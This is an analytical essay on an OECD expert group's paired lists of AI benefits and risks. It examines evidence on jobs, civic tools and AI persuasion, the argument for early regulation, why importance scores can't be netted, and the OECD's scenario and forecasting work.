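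Workers' own reports support this. In OECD surveys in finance and manufacturing in early 2022, about four in five workers who used AI said it had improved their performance, and three in five said they enjoyed their work more. But the surveys covered only those two sectors and predate ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about programmers or translators whose main task AI can now do.

The surveys also leave out anyone who didn't get a job. Suppose a firm has ten junior analysts who rate their work 6 out of 10. It buys an AI system and doesn't replace four who leave. The remaining six rate their work 7. Average job quality has risen, but four graduates who might have joined the firm have to look elsewhere. The OECD's claim would be true for the people surveyed, but young people could still be worse off.

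It is unclear how often this is happening. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Head Topics (November 2026), in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, reported that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else, such as a weak economy, explains at least part of the fall. The findings may differ simply because the two countries do. Neither finding shows whether the remaining jobs are better.

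The OECD also warns that employers could use AI to monitor staff, which could undermine labour rights and make jobs worse. The same product may both help workers and monitor them. For example, software that suggests answers to a call-centre worker has to process the conversation, and a manager could use the resulting record to count every pause. The worker would have less tedious work but more pressure. Whether the job improves would depend on what the employer may record and who can see it, both of which governments can regulate.

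### Citizens and institutions

For item 9, the OECD expects AI to help citizens make informed decisions and to help civil society organisations monitor governments and campaign for change. Its 50 examples of citizen participation offer some support, but the OECD says most AI adoption in this area is still ad hoc or at the pilot stage, with local governments leading it. The examples also come from consultations, in which the government usually chooses the question and decides what to do with the answers, however well AI summarises them.

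The OECD also warns that badly chosen data could misrepresent what participants want, and that people with little digital access could be left out. It recommends keeping low-tech alternatives for them. It asks governments to take particular care where misuse of AI "could undermine the civic space", and suggests regulation and ethical frameworks that protect civil freedoms.

A harder problem is that the skills that make a chatbot good at informing people also make it good at persuading them. To explain a ballot measure well, it has to find relevant evidence, put it simply and answer objections. A campaigner does the same, but chooses evidence that favours one side. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

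The donation result is especially convincing because people gave money instead of only saying they had changed their minds. Such tools could greatly help a small charity that can't afford canvassers, but larger organisations, companies and governments can use them too and can afford to reach more people. The study shows that AI can change what people do, which isn't the same as helping them make an informed choice. To make an informed choice, users would at least need to know who set up the chatbot and for what purpose.

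AI has helped outsiders check those in power in a few cases, although the best known are quite old. In 2016, volunteers in Brazil started Operação Serenata de Amor, a project whose software searched the expense claims of members of Congress for unusual items, such as implausibly expensive meals. It posted suspicious claims on Twitter so that the public could ask the politicians about them. The project combined items 9 and 10, and it was possible only because Congress already published the claims. An unusual expense isn't proof of wrongdoing, so a person still had to investigate.

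Brazil's federal audit court uses a tool called Alice to scan new public tenders and alert auditors to possible problems. The court can suspend a suspicious tender before the government spends the money, while the volunteers could only ask for an explanation afterwards. The OECD adds that greater transparency builds trust in institutions, but either tool could at first reduce trust, since people who learn about irregular spending have good reason to trust the government less until it fixes the problem.

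## How the report sets benefits against risks

In its abstract and summary article, the OECD lists ten priority risks beside the ten benefits, but it doesn't total either list or say whether the benefits outweigh the risks. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD three months later, restates both lists and doesn't weigh them against each other either. The OECD does say that getting AI's benefits and reaching a desirable future "necessitates mitigating its risks".

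### The ten risks and where they overlap with the benefits

The OECD describes all ten risks as already present:

1. Cyberattacks that are more sophisticated or take less skill
2. Manipulation and disinformation
3. Races between companies or countries that put speed before safety
4. Misaligned objectives, where a system pursues something other than what people intended
5. Too much power in the hands of a few companies or countries
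6. Accidents and disasters in critical systems, such as hospitals and power grids
7. Invasive surveillance and loss of privacy
8. Governments that can't keep up with the technology
9. Opaque systems that make it hard to hold anyone accountable
10. Worse inequality

The report lists lower inequality as a benefit and higher inequality as a risk. Both could happen at once, though only on different measures of inequality. For example, AI might raise the wages of the poorest workers in rich countries, which would narrow the gaps within those countries and widen the gap with poor ones.

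Information is different because the good and bad outcomes can happen together. Suppose people in a town see 100 accurate news items a week and 10 false ones. AI then raises the accurate items to 200 and the false ones to 100. Residents now have twice as much reliable information, as the OECD hopes, but the share of items that are false has risen from 9% to 33%.

The third overlap is between transparent institutions and opaque AI. A welfare office could use AI to publish every payment it makes, then reject claims with a model that its own staff can't explain, so the public would know more about its spending but less about how it decides claims. The OECD calls opacity a cross-cutting risk because it can make many other risks worse.

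The claim that AI's benefits depend on governments dealing with its risks is strongest where the lists of benefits and risks overlap. A government can't reduce inequality with AI while AI is increasing it, so reducing the risk and getting the benefit are almost the same task. Elsewhere the claim seems too strong. AlphaFold's protein structures are useful to drug researchers even if deepfakes spread unchecked. Risks can shrink or cancel such benefits, but not every benefit has to wait until governments have dealt with the risks.

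### The argument for acting now

The OECD's case for government action is spread across its article. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI could bring very large benefits.
2. Its risks could grow significantly if governments don't intervene.
3. Policy can influence both.
4. Governments should therefore act on both now.

The claim about large benefits is fairly safe, since it only says "could". It doesn't show that governments are needed to produce them, though.

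Whether risks will grow without intervention depends on who bears the harm. A bank has a strong reason to fix a chatbot that gives away the bank's money, but a developer has much less reason to stop criminals from using its model to defraud other companies' customers. The OECD's claim that risks will grow is therefore convincing for cyberattacks, disinformation and racing, where much of the harm falls on outsiders, and weaker for faults that mainly hurt the firm that made or bought the system. The OECD reports that one participant at the June 2024 meeting wanted the group to look at the evidence for each risk and prioritise the risks with the strongest support.

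The claim that policy can influence both is in some tension with the OECD's own list, which includes government incapacity among the ten risks. The survey can't settle the matter, because members rated actionability on the assumption that political will existed. One member told the September 2023 meeting what governments would need before they could regulate AI well. The OECD recorded four conditions:

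- technical capacity, with the budget and authority to use it
- legal power to impose penalties
- enough international collaboration to prevent "substitution effects", which presumably means companies moving risky work to countries with weaker rules
- political support in communities around the world

Few governments are likely to meet all four, so the premise describes what policy could do more than what it will do.

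Even if all three premises are true, governments should act now only if waiting would be worse. The OECD argues that it would be, because some trends become difficult or impossible to reverse. This is plausible for surveillance, for example, because a police force that has built its work around face recognition will resist giving it up.

At the group's first meeting in July 2023, some members raised the opposite worry, that a tendency to regulate too early and too fast on hypothetical harms could stop benefits from arising, the OECD reported. They suggested that the group develop plausible future scenarios and test current and proposed regulations against them.

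Delaying a useful AI system can do a lot of harm. Suppose a diagnostic system would save 1,000 lives a year, and a government holds it back for two years of testing. The delay leads to 2,000 deaths that the system would have prevented. If there was a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would have killed 30,000 people, and testing was sure to find it, testing prevents 3,000 deaths on average and the delay does more good than harm. If the chance was 5%, testing prevents only 1,500 deaths on average and the delay does more harm than good. When a harm is hypothetical, nobody knows whether 10% or 5% is right, so the disagreement is hard to resolve.

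Another member argued that regulation can also encourage good uses of AI and help democracies avoid depending on large, opaque companies. This is a partial answer, because the content of a rule can matter as much as its timing. A hospital may refuse to buy a diagnostic system because it is unclear who would be liable for a mistake, and a clear liability rule could remove that obstacle. But a rule against systems that can't explain their reasoning might keep the same system out of the hospital.

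The objection is strongest against bans. According to the OECD, one expert warned in November 2024 that "red lines", meaning prohibited uses of AI, could also restrict useful applications, and proposed studying these side effects. The OECD's texts differ on how strict the prohibitions should be. In the article, red-line uses "should be explicitly banned", while Perset and colleagues only ask governments to "consider approaches to restrict or prevent" certain uses. The softer wording would let governments prohibit the tracking of protesters but allow a search for a missing child. There was more agreement about a full ban on advanced AI. In September 2023, experts seemed to agree that it would be harmful, while more controlled release might help.

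### Where the emphasis falls

The two lists are equal in length, but the work around them has focused more on risks from early on. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) describes a planned final report that would draw conclusions on "potential risks and governance opportunities" and make policy recommendations. That description doesn't mention benefits.

In the survey, members also rated risks as somewhat more important than benefits. The OECD then used the early results to draft six desirable and six undesirable futures. The table below puts opposing futures side by side, except in the final row, where the two aren't true opposites.

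| Desirable future | Undesirable future |
|---|---|
| Controls on training and using high-risk models | No governance of high-risk models |
| Strong technical tools for safe and ethical AI | No such tools |
| International cooperation on safety and ethics | A race to the bottom between countries |
| Widely distributed benefits | Benefits for a select few |
| Controls against excessive concentration of power | Harmful concentration of power |
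| An empowered public with strong democratic oversight | Frequent misuse by malicious actors |

Only one desirable future explicitly mentions benefits, and it concerns how they are distributed. None describes cured diseases, faster growth or better schools. The selection method may partly explain this. If the OECD ranked risks, benefits and solutions together before keeping the top 20%, the higher scores for risks would have excluded benefits.

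The ten policy actions in the OECD's article have a similar slant:

1. Set clear rules, especially on liability
2. Restrict or ban harmful uses
3. Make developers disclose key information about their systems
4. Manage risks throughout a system's life
5. Reduce competitive racing
6. Invest in safety research
7. Prepare workers for disruption
8. Empower civil society
9. Prevent excessive concentration of power
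10. Target policies at specific benefits

Seven of these mainly limit harm. Retraining workers and empowering civil society partly limit harm and partly produce benefits, since the OECD wants civil society groups to monitor AI's effects and also use AI tools for the public good. Only the last directly aims to produce benefits, and the OECD's examples are incentives for AI in healthcare and climate action.

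There is a good case for emphasizing risks. Companies will pursue many of the benefits without being told to, because they can sell a new drug or a faster logistics system, but they can't sell the absence of a disinformation campaign. Some harms are also hard to undo, while a government that misses a benefit can often get it later. Members were rating how much governments should focus on each item, so higher scores for risks may simply reflect where governments are most needed.

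But several of the ten benefits have no obvious paying customer, because they would help people such as poor farmers, pupils whose parents can't afford tutors, and volunteers who check politicians' expenses. These benefits need public action as much as most of the risks do, yet the list covers them all with a single general item at the end. The emphasis on risks is therefore reasonable for commercial benefits but much harder to defend for poverty, education and civic life.

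The members suspected that familiarity had raised the scores for risks. This is reasonable, since AI safety is something people can grasp, but the scores can't confirm it. They would show the same pattern whether members were biased towards familiar dangers or correctly saw that risks need more government attention.

Published criticism of the 2024 report seems scarce. Coverage such as PPC Land's *OECD Expert Group maps future AI landscape* mainly summarises it. The most useful objections came from the group's own members before the report appeared.

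### Why the scores can't be subtracted

Subtracting the survey's importance ratings for risks from those for benefits does not show whether the benefits outweigh the risks. For example, if members gave better healthcare an average importance of 8.0 and cyberattacks an average of 8.5, subtracting the second from the first would give −0.5, but this would not mean a small net loss.

A benefit can score lower than a risk even when the expected gain is larger than the expected harm. Suppose members of the Expert Group expected AI to bring healthcare gains worth $900 billion and cyberattacks to cost $200 billion. They might still give healthcare the lower score, because hospitals and companies would deliver most of the gain themselves, while only governments could coordinate a defence against the attacks. The world would be $700 billion better off overall. If the two amounts were swapped, it would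 be $700 billion worse off, yet members could have good reasons to give the same scores.

The steps on the scale also have no fixed size. A member who gave one issue a 10 and another an 8 could think the first was twice as important as the second, or fifty times as important.

Adding up the scores on each list would be worse. The OECD counts healthcare and education as one benefit, so splitting them into two entries that each score about 8 would add about 8 points to the total without changing the benefits themselves. Adding up the risks would also count some events twice. If a race between companies leads to poor testing and then to a power cut, that event belongs under both racing and accidents in critical systems.

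Counting real events wouldn't solve this either. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses machine learning to find reports of AI-related harm in the international media. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the media probably makes its data incomplete and possibly unrepresentative. The media would report a hospital AI killing a patient but might not report one catching a thousand tumours slightly earlier.

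A full comparison of benefits and risks would need the probability of each outcome, its size in a common unit, and a way to handle overlaps. Governments rarely need one, because the useful comparison is usually between two policies rather than between AI and no AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster costing $500 billion, and a safety rule would halve that chance. The rule would cost $5 billion to enforce and delay $10 billion of benefits. It would prevent an average loss of $25 billion, so it is worth $10 billion overall, whatever the total value of AI. At the first meeting, one member suggested something close to this by asking for a clear framework for analysing trade-offs in different sectors of society.

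### Scenarios and forecasts

The OECD has tried other methods that relate benefits and risks more closely than parallel lists do. Scenarios from the Expert Group on AI Futures were a key input when the OECD's Global Strategy Group discussed the future of AI governance on 15 and 16 October 2024. Canada and Greece co-chaired the meeting, and the OECD invited non-member countries, business representatives and trade unions to the first part.

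The OECD's four scenarios differ in how far global governance achieves safety and responsibility, and how far it achieves inclusion and access. Governance achieves both aims in the best scenario, neither in the worst, and puts one ahead of the other in the remaining two. For example, countries might approve an AI tutor only after years of costly testing, so that it is reliable but only rich school systems can afford it. Or they might let every school have it immediately, including schools where it teaches mistakes and leaks pupils' data.

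This improves on two lists because it shows that pursuing one goal can damage the other. However, neither question covers how large the benefits are, so a world with safe, widely available AI that achieved very little would still score well on both.

The forecasting exercise with Hypermind was more ambitious, since it was meant to estimate the probabilities of the benefits and risks that the expert group had identified. The OECD called it experimental and hoped it would also show how much experts disagreed. Members were due to receive invitations in July 2024, but the OECD's summary of the November meeting includes no results. Probabilities alone wouldn't show whether the benefits outweigh the risks, because that also depends on how large each benefit or harm would be.

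The more recent *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes what AI might be able to do and does not address whether the outcomes would be good or bad.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do many tasks that take people hours, but need substantial human support |
| Progress slows | Do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days |
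| Progress continues | Do many professional digital tasks that might take people a month |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people in cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals |

Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities for the four scenarios and argue that the evidence can't rule any of them out. They used information available up to October 2025, and the stalled scenario is now outdated. It assumes AI levels off at roughly its 2025 abilities, but in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Problems, as Live Science (September 2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*. Progress could still stall before 2030, but at a higher level of ability.

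Faster progress doesn't clearly favour either list. A system that can work alone for a month could run a long series of laboratory experiments or a long cyberattack. The scenarios are most useful for the kind of test members proposed in 2023. A government could ask, for instance, whether a rule requiring a person to approve every decision by an AI system would still make sense if the system did a month's work in an afternoon.

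The International AI Safety Report takes a narrower approach. It grew out of the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at a summit in Britain, and is chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a member of the OECD's expert group. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, in 2024 as a synthesis of research on AI's capabilities and risks. That description doesn't mention benefits, but Bengio and a colleague told the expert group in November 2024 that general-purpose AI offers great opportunity if properly governed. They also said that experts disagree about some risks mainly because they expect AI to advance at different speeds.

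The safety report's narrower mandate lets it examine risks in more depth, while the OECD's broader mandate makes it harder for governments to forget what they could lose by being too cautious. Bengio's team was asked to study risks, so the length of its discussion of risks is not evidence that the risks outweigh the benefits.
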